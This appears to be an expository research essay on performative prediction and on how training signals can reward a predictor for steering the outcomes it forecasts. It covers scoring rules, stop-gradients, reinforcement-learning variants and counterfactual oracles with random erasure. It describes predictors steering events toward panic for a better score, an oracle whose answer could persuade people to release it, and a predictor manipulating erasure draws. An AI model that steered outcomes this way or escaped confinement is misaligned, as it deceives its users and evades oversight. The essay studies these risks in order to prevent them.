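# Keeping a predictor's training signal blind to the effects of its own outputs

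## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A performative forecast is one that affects the event it is about. Forecasts about people are often performative because those people can read the forecast and act on it, while forecasts of natural events mostly are not. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers switch to it and the road fills. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it shows the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Both examples come from *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the branch of machine learning that studies such forecasts.

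A predictor is a system whose only output is a forecast, usually a probability; older papers call it an oracle. Some researchers hope that this restriction would make a powerful AI safer than one that acts. But people consult a predictor in order to act on its answer, as Heitzig (2026) points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, so the forecast becomes one of the causes of what happens next. Engineers normally train predictors by rewarding accuracy, so training could reward forecasts for helping to bring about the outcomes they predict.

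### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for an initially false belief that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) imagines the Last National Bank in 1932, a sound institution until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors queue to take out their money. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton thought this happened only in human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, for example, does not affect its orbit.

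Merton also noted that the person who spread the rumour "will cite the actual course of events as proof", although the bank would have survived for years without the rumour. Anyone who checks forecasts only against outcomes cannot tell whether a forecaster foresaw the run or started it.

In a footnote, Merton calls the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy a "suicidal prophecy". It changes people's behaviour so that the predicted event doesn't happen, as when a forecast of an empty road draws drivers to it. Later writers gave self-fulfilling prophecies other names, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and "Barnesian performativity". *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, traces both to the same idea.

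### Can a public forecast be correct?

In 1928, twenty years before Merton's essay, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle. He wrote that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014), a history of the first American economic forecasters, describes how Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes trying to guess what Professor Moriarty will do while Moriarty tries to guess what Holmes will do, a calculation neither can finish. Morgenstern thought the problem was worse in an economy because far more than two people are guessing.

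Correcting a forecast for people's reactions to it leads to a regress. A forecaster works out what will happen and announces it, and people's reactions make the forecast wrong. A more careful forecaster allows for those reactions and announces a corrected figure, but people then react to that figure, and so on without end.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954, as did Herbert Simon, separately. Simon wrote about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices. They distinguished private forecasts, which don't influence events, from public ones, and asked when a public forecast could change events and still come true.

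Their answer depends on the response function, the map f from the announced probability p to the probability f(p) that the event then has. A bank like Merton's gives a simple case. Suppose a predictor estimates the probability that depositors will run on a certain bank this month. If the forecast stays unread, the probability of a run is 0.2. If a newspaper publishes it, the probability becomes

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p.

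| Published forecast p | Probability of a run, f(p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 |

Publishing a forecast calms depositors if it is reassuring and frightens them if it is alarming. The forecast of 0.2 is correct as long as nobody sees it, but publishing it raises the probability to 0.22. Publishing 0.25 makes the probability exactly 0.25. A forecast that is still correct once announced is self-consistent. It satisfies f(p) = p, where f(p) is the probability after p is published, so p is a fixed point of f.

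The 1954 papers proved that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the resulting probability jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's argument as a drawing exercise in a square, with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Self-consistent forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of f starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Anyone who draws the curve without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch the diagonal. Algebraically, f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals 0 for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts over more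 than two outcomes.

For the bank, solving 0.1 + 0.6p = p gives p = 0.25. This is the only solution because the line is flatter than the diagonal and so crosses it only once. A curved response function may cross the diagonal several times.

A self-consistent forecast can exist even when the successive corrections in Morgenstern's regress never settle. Suppose that announcing a probability p of a jam on a road makes the true probability 1 − p. A forecaster who starts at 0.2 has to correct to 0.8, then back to 0.2, forever. Yet 0.5 is self-consistent, and a forecaster who knows the response function can work it out in advance and announce it once. At the bank, the corrections run 0.2, 0.22, 0.232, 0.2392 and do settle, approaching 0.25. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to be about sequences like this one. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that this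 was a tempting mistake.

A correct public forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it, because the response function is hard to know. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) objects that the forecaster needs the whole model of the market, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that every degree of belief has its own self-consistent answer. In the bank example, if depositors gave the newspaper only half as much weight, so that the probability of a run moved only halfway from 0.2 to 0.1 + 0.6p, the response function would be 0.15 + 0.3p and the self-consistent forecast would be about 0.21 instead of 0.25.

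Critics have also challenged the assumption of continuity. John Barrow, in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, insisted that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things like choices. This objection has some force against Simon's vote shares, which change by whole votes, but less against probabilities. A depositor either withdraws her money or leaves it, but the chance that she withdraws can vary smoothly with what she reads. Probabilities do jump, however, when somebody acts on a threshold. Suppose the government guarantees all deposits as soon as the published forecast reaches 0.3, and that the probability of a run is 0.1 with the guarantee and 0.6 without it. Every forecast below 0.3 is then too low and every forecast of 0.3 or more is too high, so no self-consistent forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related failure in a model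 of a whole economy under uncertainty, where a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

The most general reply so far comes from Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, who drops continuity and also drops the assumption that the forecaster knows the response function. The price is that the forecaster may have to choose at random between forecasts, and that "correct" takes on a statistical meaning. Write x for the known facts of a case, p for the forecast and y for the outcome. The forecaster picks a collection of tests c and requires, for each one, that

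|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over cases and ε a small tolerance. In words, the errors must nearly cancel out, both overall and under every weighting of cases in the collection. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can find such forecasts by publishing and watching what happens, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of cases.

With the deposit guarantee, a forecaster could publish 0.299 on 40% of occasions and 0.3 on the other 60%. The probability of a run would be 0.6 after the first forecast and 0.1 after the second, so runs would follow 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 30% of the time, as someone reading "about 0.3" would expect. This kind of correctness can be weak. Both true probabilities are far from the forecast, and a test fine enough to separate 0.299 from 0.3 would show the error. Perdomo strengthens the objection by constructing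 a case in which forecasts pass every test in a very broad class and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

Morgenstern was wrong that a forecast's influence on events is enough to rule out a correct public forecast. Publishing a correct forecast may still be a bad idea. The bank's self-consistent forecast is accurate, but publishing it raises the risk of a run from 20% to 25%.

### Turning accuracy into a score

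To train a predictor, engineers need accuracy as a number. Let y = 1 if the run happens and y = 0 if it does not. The squared-error rule, or Brier rule, gives the forecast p the score

S(p, y) = −(y − p)²,

and the logarithmic rule gives it

S(p, y) = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

Under both rules, 0 is a perfect score and anything lower is worse. The logarithmic rule is also the one commonly used in AI. Developers train large language models by minimising its negative as the loss, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

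Both are proper scoring rules, which means that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, provided the report cannot affect the outcome. More exactly, let S(p; q) be the expected score of the report p when the event has probability q. The rule is proper if S(q; q) ≥ S(p; q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if any report other than q does worse. For the squared-error rule a line of algebra shows why this holds:

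S(p; q) = −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The report p appears only in the first term, which is largest when p = q. For the logarithmic rule, the derivative of the expected score with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q.

If nobody reads the bank forecast, q is 0.2 whatever the predictor reports. Reporting 0.2 then gives an expected squared-error score of −0.16, reporting 0.3 gives −0.17 and reporting 0.5 gives −0.25, so the honest report scores best. Once the newspaper prints the forecast, q becomes f(p). Honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to score best, because that guarantee requires q not to depend on the report.

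### Old records and new outcomes

Most modern predictors learn by gradient descent. A predictor's output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each training case, the software compares the output with the outcome and computes a loss, usually the score with its sign reversed. It then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest predictor, the forecast p is the only parameter. The squared-error loss is (p − y)², where y is 1 if a run happened that month and 0 if not. Its derivative is 2(p − y), so with a step size of 0.1, a forecast of 0.5 falls to 0.4 after a month without a run and rises to 0.6 after a month with one. The cause of the run does not affect the step, because y only records whether a run happened.

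Whether a predictor's outputs can affect the outcomes it trains on depends on when those outcomes happened. An engineer can train it on an archive, such as the histories of several thousand banks up to 2020. Each bank had failed or survived before the predictor produced its first output, so nothing it outputs during training can change the record. The engineer can instead train it on outcomes as they arrive. A newspaper prints the forecast at the start of the month, depositors read it, and at the end of the month the engineer scores the forecast against what they did, which is partly an effect of the forecast.

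Standard machine-learning theory assumes that the process generating the data stays fixed, whatever the model predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a newer theory that replaces the fixed data distribution D with a distribution D(θ), which depends on the parameters θ of the model in use. Developers were already responding to changes in the data before this theory was developed. They routinely retrain a deployed model on recent data when the world drifts away from what the model learned, and the model itself may have caused some of that drift. Perdomo gives the example of predicting heart disease, where the prediction influences treatment, which changes who falls ill.

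We call a training signal blind if it never rewards an output for an outcome that the output caused. Scoring the published bank forecast at the end of the month is not blind, because publishing 0.9 raises the probability of a run from 0.2 to 0.64. If the run comes, the forecast earns a nearly perfect score of −0.01, partly for a panic it helped to start. Which training arrangements are blind, and what do we lose by using them?

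## What accuracy training rewards when forecasts move outcomes

Once a newspaper prints a forecast, the predictor can raise its expected score either by moving the forecast closer to the true probability or by moving the true probability to a value that is easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues separate these two effects with a short calculation in the supplement to their 2023 paper.

### Matching the outcome and moving it

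The expected score of a published forecast is an average over the two possible outcomes:

S(p; f(p)) = f(p) S(p, 1) + (1 − f(p)) S(p, 0).

The forecast p enters this formula both through the scores and through the probability f(p). Differentiating with the product rule therefore gives a sum of two terms:

matching term = f(p) S′(p, 1) + (1 − f(p)) S′(p, 0)

influence term = f′(p) [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

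Here S′ is the derivative of the score with respect to the forecast, with the outcome held fixed. The matching term is the gradient the predictor would get if the probability were fixed at its current value. The influence term is the derivative of the probability with respect to the forecast, multiplied by how much higher the predictor scores if the event happens than if it doesn't.

Oesterheld and colleagues write the same split using G(p) = S(p; p), the expected score of a correct forecast. The gradient is then

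G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p) G′(p).

For the usual scoring rules, G″ is positive, so the matching term is zero only when the forecast is self-consistent. With more than two outcomes, the derivatives become vectors and matrices, but the split is the same. A training signal is blind if it contains the matching term but not the influence term.

Under squared error the gradient is 2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1). For the bank, where f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p, it takes these values:

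| Forecast p | Probability of a run | Matching term | Influence term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | −0.52 | 0.48 | −0.04 |

A positive number pushes the forecast up and a negative one pushes it down. The matching term alone brings the forecast to 0.25 from either side. The sum is negative for every forecast below 1, so a predictor trained on it moves to 0. The expected loss, 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p², is also lowest at p = 0. Announcing 0 makes the true probability 0.1, so the forecast is wrong, but its expected loss is 0.1, compared with 0.1875 for the correct forecast of 0.25.

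The logarithmic rule gives a milder version of the same result. A forecast of exactly 0 risks an infinite penalty, so the best-scoring forecast is about 0.047. With that forecast, the probability of a run is about 0.128.

In this example depositors gain from the predictor's dishonesty, because runs happen 10% of the time instead of 25%. That is luck. Squared error rewards predictable outcomes, and a certain run is as predictable as a certain calm. Oesterheld and colleagues give another bank, whose response function curves:

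f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The bank has three self-consistent forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under squared error, the best-scoring forecast is instead 1, which makes the probability of a run 0.946 and the expected loss 0.054. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would be correct, but each has an expected loss of 0.09. A predictor that accounts for its own influence would therefore forecast a run with certainty, and a run would nearly always follow.

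### How far the best-scoring forecast strays

Such cases can arise under every strictly proper scoring rule, even when the public is not very reactive. For any such rule, and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function whose only self-consistent forecast is that probability and under which some other forecast scores better. This is possible even if a change in the forecast always moves the probability by a smaller amount. For example, if f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, with an expected squared-error loss of 0.25. A forecast of 0 makes the probability 0.05 and lowers the expected loss to 0.05.

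They also prove that, for a randomly drawn smooth response function and under mild conditions on the draw, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being both self-consistent and strictly between 0 and 1. The gradient split explains why. At a best-scoring forecast in that range, the matching and influence terms must add up to zero. If the forecast is also self-consistent, the matching term is zero, so the influence term must be zero too. This happens only if the forecast has no influence at exactly that point or the predictor scores equally well whichever outcome occurs. Under squared error, the two scores are equal only at p = 0.5.

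The same equation measures the error. Setting the sum to zero and rearranging gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) G′(p) / G″(p).

For squared error, the right-hand side is f′(p)(p − ½), so the forecast differs from the resulting probability by at most half the slope of the response function. When the best-scoring forecast is 0 or 1, the gradient may not be zero, but the formula still gives an upper limit on the error. For the bank, the limit is 0.3 and the actual error is 0.1. Under the logarithmic rule, the error is at most about 0.22 times the slope.

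A forecast can be further from the self-consistent forecast than from the probability it produces. If the response function's slope never exceeds some L below 1, the distance to the self-consistent forecast is at most the forecast's error (its gap from the probability it produces) divided by 1 − L. The bank example reaches this bound exactly, with an error of 0.1 and a distance of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The bound becomes useless as L approaches 1. Oesterheld and colleagues construct cases where the only self-consistent forecast is near one end of the scale and the best-scoring forecast is near the other, even though the best-scoring forecast is still nearly accurate.

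To estimate the typical size of the errors, they simulated forecasts over five outcomes. For each of 1,000 random linear response functions, they searched for the forecast with the best expected quadratic score, which is equivalent to squared error. They abandoned 52 searches that took longer than two minutes. In the other 948, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.100 from the probabilities it produced and 0.152 from the self-consistent forecast. These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. Shifting seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.100.

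The error had a correlation of about 0.31 with the strength of the influence and a higher one, 0.41, with how lopsided the self-consistent forecast was. A predictor has more to gain by exaggerating when one outcome is already likely. The averages show that noticeable errors can occur without a carefully built counterexample, but they should not be read as estimates for any actual forecasting service, because real audiences don't respond like randomly drawn matrices.

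### Changing the scoring rule

If squared error gives the wrong incentive, perhaps another proper rule would give a better one. The error formula suggests how to look for it: choose a rule for which G′/G″ is small everywhere. An exponential does this. With G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K at every forecast, and the score is

S(p, y) = e^(Kp) (1 + K(y − p)).

With K = 60, the best-scoring forecast for the bank is 0.275, which makes the probability of a run 0.265, reducing the error to 0.01. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for two outcomes, a rule of this kind can make the error arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how steeply the public responds.

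The drawback is that the scoring rule's stakes vary greatly with the true probability. At K = 60, a small misreport is penalized about 22,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A human forecaster paid this way might have millions of dollars at stake on one question and a few cents on the next. A model trained this way may learn to predict well near two thirds and poorly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for every proper scoring rule that keeps the error below ε, the ratio between the largest and smallest stakes grows exponentially in 1/ε.

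The repair fails altogether with three or more outcomes. For any strength of influence, there is an error that no proper scoring rule can rule out, and when the influence is weak, this error is at least proportional to it. A forecast over three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and the triangle contains curves along which every correct forecast earns the same score. A predictor can misreport along such a curve while losing little score. The proof constructs a public that reacts to the misreport by shifting the outcomes in the direction that raises the predictor's score. Two-outcome forecasts lie on a line, which contains no such curves.

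Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits instead. An expert reports p, the event's probability before the forecast was r, and an auditor imposes a penalty that grows with the distance between the two. In one of Chan's models the forecast draws the probability towards itself, so that it becomes αp + (1 − α)r. The bank fits this model with α = 0.6 and r = 0.25, if we suppose that the probability without a forecast was 0.25 and not 0.2. When the expected penalty is (k/2)(p − r)² and k is greater than 4α − 2, the best report under squared error is

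p = r + α(2r − 1) / (k + 2 − 4α),

or the nearest end of the scale if this falls outside it. At the bank, a penalty of k = 2 gives a report of 0.0625 and k = 10 gives about 0.219. Heavier penalties bring the report closer to 0.25, but no finite penalty brings it all the way. Chan proves that this holds for every strictly proper rule whenever r is strictly between 0 and 1 and not exactly one half. The audit penalty is flat at the honest report, so it offers no resistance to the first small step away from it, while the influence term is already pushing.

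Chan proposes giving the expert a fixed payment whatever happens, with a penalty for failing an audit. The reward then no longer depends on the outcome, so the influence term disappears and the honest report is best. Chan doubts that this carries over to algorithms, because it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on them. An engineer could easily add a penalty to a loss function. Finding an auditor who knows what the probability would have been is harder, because anyone who could reliably work that out would have less need of the predictor.

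The rule also has a different target from self-consistency. In Chan's second model, an extreme forecast pushes the probability towards one half, as when supporters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. If the candidate's chance was 0.8 and the expert announces 0.8, the expert passes the audit, but the published forecast is wrong because the announcement lowers the chance to 0.692.

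### Optimal predictors and stable predictors

Machine-learning researchers found the same split. In *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when an organisation keeps retraining a model whose predictions change the data. They define a model's performative risk as its expected loss on the data that result from deploying it. Risk(θ, D(φ)) denotes the expected loss of the model with parameters θ on the data produced by deploying the model with parameters φ, so the performative risk of θ is Risk(θ, D(θ)). A model is performatively optimal if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ. A model φ is performatively stable if no θ has a lower Risk(θ, D(φ)) than φ itself.

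The bank's predictor has one parameter, the forecast itself. The optimal model outputs 0 and the stable one outputs 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the forecast is the only parameter and the scoring rule is strictly proper, a forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent. A more complicated model can be stable without being correct in every case, because stability requires only that its forecasts be the best its form allows on the data they produce.

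A model can have either property without the other. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that an optimal model need not be the best model for the data it produces. When the predictor at the bank announces a run probability of 0, runs occur 10% of the time. On those outcomes, a forecast of 0.1 would have a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the forecast of 0. An analyst reviewing the records would conclude that the predictor was miscalibrated and replace 0 with 0.1. But publishing 0.1 would raise the probability of a run to 0.16 and the loss to 0.138.

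Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into learning, which means fitting the data that the current model produces, and steering, which means changing the data to something easier to fit. Suppose the newspaper currently prints 0.25 and the engineer considers printing 0 instead. On current outcomes, the change would raise the loss from 0.1875 to 0.25. But printing 0 would also calm depositors, and this steering effect would lower the loss by 0.15, to 0.10, which more than offsets the worse fit.

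An engineer can check whether a model is stable by testing whether any other model would have fitted the existing data better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data they produce never contradict them. An engineer can't check optimality this way, because existing data don't show what would have happened under a model that nobody deployed.

Repeated retraining leads to stable models under certain conditions. At the bank, retraining from 0.2 follows the same path as the forecaster's successive corrections, and each round covers 40% of the remaining distance to 0.25. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove a general version that depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the parameters. The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. The strong convexity γ is a lower limit on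 how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If

ε < γ/β,

then retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. For a single probability under squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition says that the response function must be less steep than the diagonal. The bank's slope of 0.6 satisfies it.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is certain to be 1 when the forecast is below 0.5 and certain to be 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. No forecast is stable in this example. The optimal forecast is 0.5, even though the outcome is then certain to be 0.

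Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also prove that the distance between optimal and stable models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L bounds how fast the loss changes as the data change. The distinction matters little when the public hardly reacts. For the bank, the bound is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.25.

A model can be stable and still predict worse than the best achievable model. Perdomo proved in 2025 that forecasts that pass the statistical tests described earlier are stable relative to the alternatives those tests cover, but can still have the highest performative risk of all. For example, suppose depositors always run if the forecast is above 0.5, never run if it is below 0.5, and run half the time if it is exactly 0.5. Announcing 0.5 is self-consistent and stable, but its expected loss of 0.25 is the worst available, while announcing 0 or 1 would be correct every time.

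Many researchers therefore treat stability as second best. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal and gives conditions under which performative risk is convex, so that an engineer can minimise it directly. A convex loss does not guarantee convex performative risk. In the bank example, squared error is convex, but the expected loss 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p² is concave.

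Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the opposite. They want forecasts that people can rely on, and they regard any further incentive as a hazard in a very capable predictor. The disagreement is partly about whether a low loss is what the organisation really wants. If it is, steering is a legitimate way to get it, but if the loss is only a means of obtaining accurate forecasts, steering defeats its purpose. For example, someone who commissions a forecast of bank runs doesn't want the predictor to make depositors panic because panic is easy to predict.

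### Which learning methods keep the influence term

The learning method, as well as the scoring rule, affects whether training rewards a predictor for its influence, because two methods that use the same scores can follow different gradients.

In an ordinary supervised update, the newspaper prints 0.2 and the engineer waits until the end of the month to update the forecast. With the step size of 0.1 used earlier, the forecast moves to 0.36 if there was a run and to 0.16 if there wasn't. A run has probability 0.22 once the forecast is published, so the average new forecast is 0.22 × 0.36 + 0.78 × 0.16 = 0.204. On average, the update moves the forecast up, towards 0.25, although moving it down would have reduced the expected loss.

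The update takes this direction because the software computes how the score would change if the forecast changed and the outcome stayed the same. The update follows the average of the gradient, E[∇S(p, y)], where y is drawn with probability f(p). Gradient ascent on the expected score would follow the gradient of the average, ∇E[S(p, y)], which also includes the effect of p on the distribution of y.

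Programmers can produce the same effect on purpose with a stop-gradient, which uses a quantity's value but treats it as a constant when differentiating. Oesterheld and colleagues write the resulting objective as S(p, ⊥f(p)), where ⊥ marks the quantity to hold constant. This objective's gradient is exactly the matching term. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson show that several training methods follow this objective, including gradient steps on single outcomes or batches and repeated retraining. If a predictor learns from the average of all its past losses and its forecasts converge, the limit is also a self-consistent forecast under mild conditions.

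Policy-gradient reinforcement learning works differently. The predictor picks its forecast at random from a distribution π, and the software makes forecasts that scored well more likely. The update follows

E[S(p, y) ∇ log π(p)],

where the gradient is taken with respect to the parameters of π. This formula never differentiates the score. It only uses the score's size, and the size reflects everything that contributed to it, including the forecast's effect on depositors. Suppose the predictor chooses between printing 0 and printing 0.25. Months with a forecast of 0 have an average loss of 0.10 and months with 0.25 have an average loss of 0.1875, so training makes 0 more and more likely. A predictor that learns a table of the average score earned by each forecast and then picks the highest, as in Q-learning, ends up in the same place.

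Evolutionary search also keeps the influence term. If there are a hundred copies of the bank, each with its own newspaper and predictor, an engineer who keeps the predictors with the lowest losses will keep those that announce 0. This happens even if no predictor has learned anything about its influence. The same is true of any selection by realised loss, including an engineer's choice between finished models, if each model's loss comes from outcomes that its own forecasts affected.

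The result depends on that last condition. Suppose the engineer instead compares the candidates on a single record, collected while the newspaper was printing 0.25. Runs occurred in 25% of months, so a forecast of 0 has a loss of 0.25, and this time the honest predictor has the lower loss, 0.1875, for its forecast of 0.25.

| Learning method | Influence term | Forecast for the bank |
|---|---|---|
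| Gradient steps on realised outcomes | Dropped | 0.25 |
| Repeated retraining on the latest outcomes | Dropped | 0.25 |
| Policy gradients | Kept | 0 |
| Learned average score for each forecast | Kept | 0 |
| Evolutionary search, each candidate on its own outcomes | Kept | 0 |
| Choice among candidates on one shared record produced at 0.25 | Dropped | 0.25 |

The forecasts in the table assume squared error and enough training to converge.

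Reinforcement learning can also drop the term if the engineer scores a different forecast from the one people read. The predictor draws two forecasts independently, the newspaper prints one, and the engineer scores the other against what happens, so the scored forecast has no effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues trace the idea to a technique called decoupled approval and suggest using it when the score cannot be differentiated.

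Conversely, an engineer can put the influence term back into ordinary training. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that deploy slightly different models, compare the resulting losses and adjust the model in the direction that lowered the loss. Other methods borrow from bandit algorithms, which balance trying new options against using the best one found so far. All of these methods require testing different models on real people, because a model's effect shows only after deployment.

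The term can also return unnoticed through an outer search that tries many learning algorithms and keeps whichever earns the best total score while its predictor is in use. Treutlein and Hudson warn that such a search would favour algorithms that exploit their influence on outcomes, even if every update inside them used a stop-gradient.

Using many forecasters can weaken the influence term without changing the scoring rule. Treutlein and Hudson model a prediction market in which the published forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports. A trader with 1% of the weight has a hundredth of the market's influence on the outcome, so accuracy dominates that trader's score. In the bank example, with squared error and equally weighted traders, the market forecast settles at about 0.206 with ten traders and about 0.246 with a hundred. The model assumes that all traders know the response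 function and don't coordinate. If the hundred traders were copies of one model trained on their joint score, they would act as a single trader.

### A forecast that still moves the outcome

Without the influence term, a predictor gets no credit for making the world more predictable, but people still read its forecasts and act on them. The bank's predictor settles on 0.25 under a training signal that was blind to its forecasts' effects throughout, and publishing 0.25 still leads to extra bank runs.

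In the curved bank, the matching term is −3(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which pushes every forecast below 0.6 towards 0.1 and every forecast above 0.6 towards 0.9. A predictor that starts at 0.55 ends up at 0.1, while one that starts at 0.65 climbs to 0.9, and the risk of a run climbs with it. Each update corrects the forecast towards the probability that the previous forecast produced. No update rewards the predictor for causing a panic, but repeated updates from 0.65 lead to one. Something similar could happen to a person who often asks a predictor what they will do next and tends to go along with the answer. Their behaviour would become more regular, and the predictor would learn that regularity.

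Training without the influence term can still arrive at 0.9, but whether it does depends on the starting point and on details of the procedure. With the term, training favours whichever available outcomes score well. Treutlein and Hudson consider training without the term safer because the forecasts are honest and because nothing selects among the self-consistent ones for a purpose that people may not share. The second reason is weaker if the result training happens to reach is a bank run. It is most reassuring when there is only one self-consistent forecast and its consequences are acceptable, and somebody would have to establish both beforehand.

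The argument also assumes that the predictor itself treats the outcome as given when it chooses a forecast. Treutlein and Hudson picture a predictor with two parts, one that chooses a forecast p to match a belief q and another that sets q to f(p). If both parts move at once, they can settle only on a self-consistent forecast. If the first part can anticipate how the second will respond, it does best by choosing the performatively optimal forecast, which restores the incentive to steer outcomes. Even when both parts move at once, a capable predictor might have to search for a self-consistent forecast, and they acknowledge that this search could itself optimise outcomes, with bad consequences. They conclude that the safest predictors would forecast only things they cannot influence.

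## Scoring only the forecasts nobody has read

A forecast that nobody reads cannot affect the event it predicts. Hiding every forecast would therefore remove the predictor's incentive to steer events, but it would also make the predictor useless. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed hiding a small, randomly chosen share of the forecasts and scoring only those. The paper called this design a counterfactual oracle, because the predictor learns to forecast what would happen if its forecast stayed hidden, even though people read nearly all of its forecasts.

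### The erasure event

At the bank, the procedure would run as follows each month:

1. The predictor produces its forecast, and a computer stores it where nobody can see it.
2. The computer draws a random number. With a small probability, say 1%, an erasure event E occurs.
3. If E occurs, nobody ever sees the forecast. At the end of the month an automatic system checks a source agreed in advance, finds out whether there was a run, and scores the forecast.
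4. If E does not occur, the computer gives the predictor a reward of zero and shuts it down. Only then does the newspaper print the forecast.

Let I_E be 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let R be the ordinary score. The reward is then

R′ = I_E R.

If the erasure has probability ε, the expected reward for a forecast p under squared error is

E[R′] = ε S(p; 0.2) = −ε[(p − 0.2)² + 0.16],

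because an unread forecast leaves the probability of a run at 0.2. The best forecast is 0.20, however small ε is. The newspaper prints it in the other 99% of months, and the true probability becomes 0.22.

For any quantity F, the best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that the answer stays hidden. The proof assumes a proper scoring rule and that E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every possible answer o, meaning that the content of a hidden answer does not affect the expected value of F.

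Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, as a worst case, that the predictor is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it from confinement, and that release would normally bring the highest reward. Under the erasure scheme, this answer earns nothing because people can read it only after the reward has been fixed at zero.

The scheme also works with learning methods that a stop-gradient cannot help. In hidden months the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast, so f′(p) = 0 and the influence term vanishes from the expected score itself. Forecasts of 0 and 0.2 would have average losses of 0.20 and 0.16 in those months, so a policy-gradient learner choosing between them would settle on 0.2, whereas training on published forecasts led it to 0.

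In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) restates the design in terms more familiar to engineers. An erasure means the computer has selected the case for training. In all other cases, the engineer can skip the update instead of recording a zero. While working out the correct label, people may look at the question but not at the predictor's answer.

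Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar scheme in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. A random draw decides whether a case will count as training data, but only after the system has answered, so a learner that cannot predict the draw cannot tell the cases that train it from the cases people use. Christiano expects that a less demanding method would usually be enough, and regards the full scheme mainly as evidence that a robust solution exists.

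The answer must not affect the draw either. Squared-error scores are never above zero, so a predictor gets more reward when its forecast is published (zero) than it would expect when an honest forecast is hidden (−0.16). If it could influence the random number, it would do best by preventing erasures. Adding 1 to every score would instead give it an incentive to cause them.

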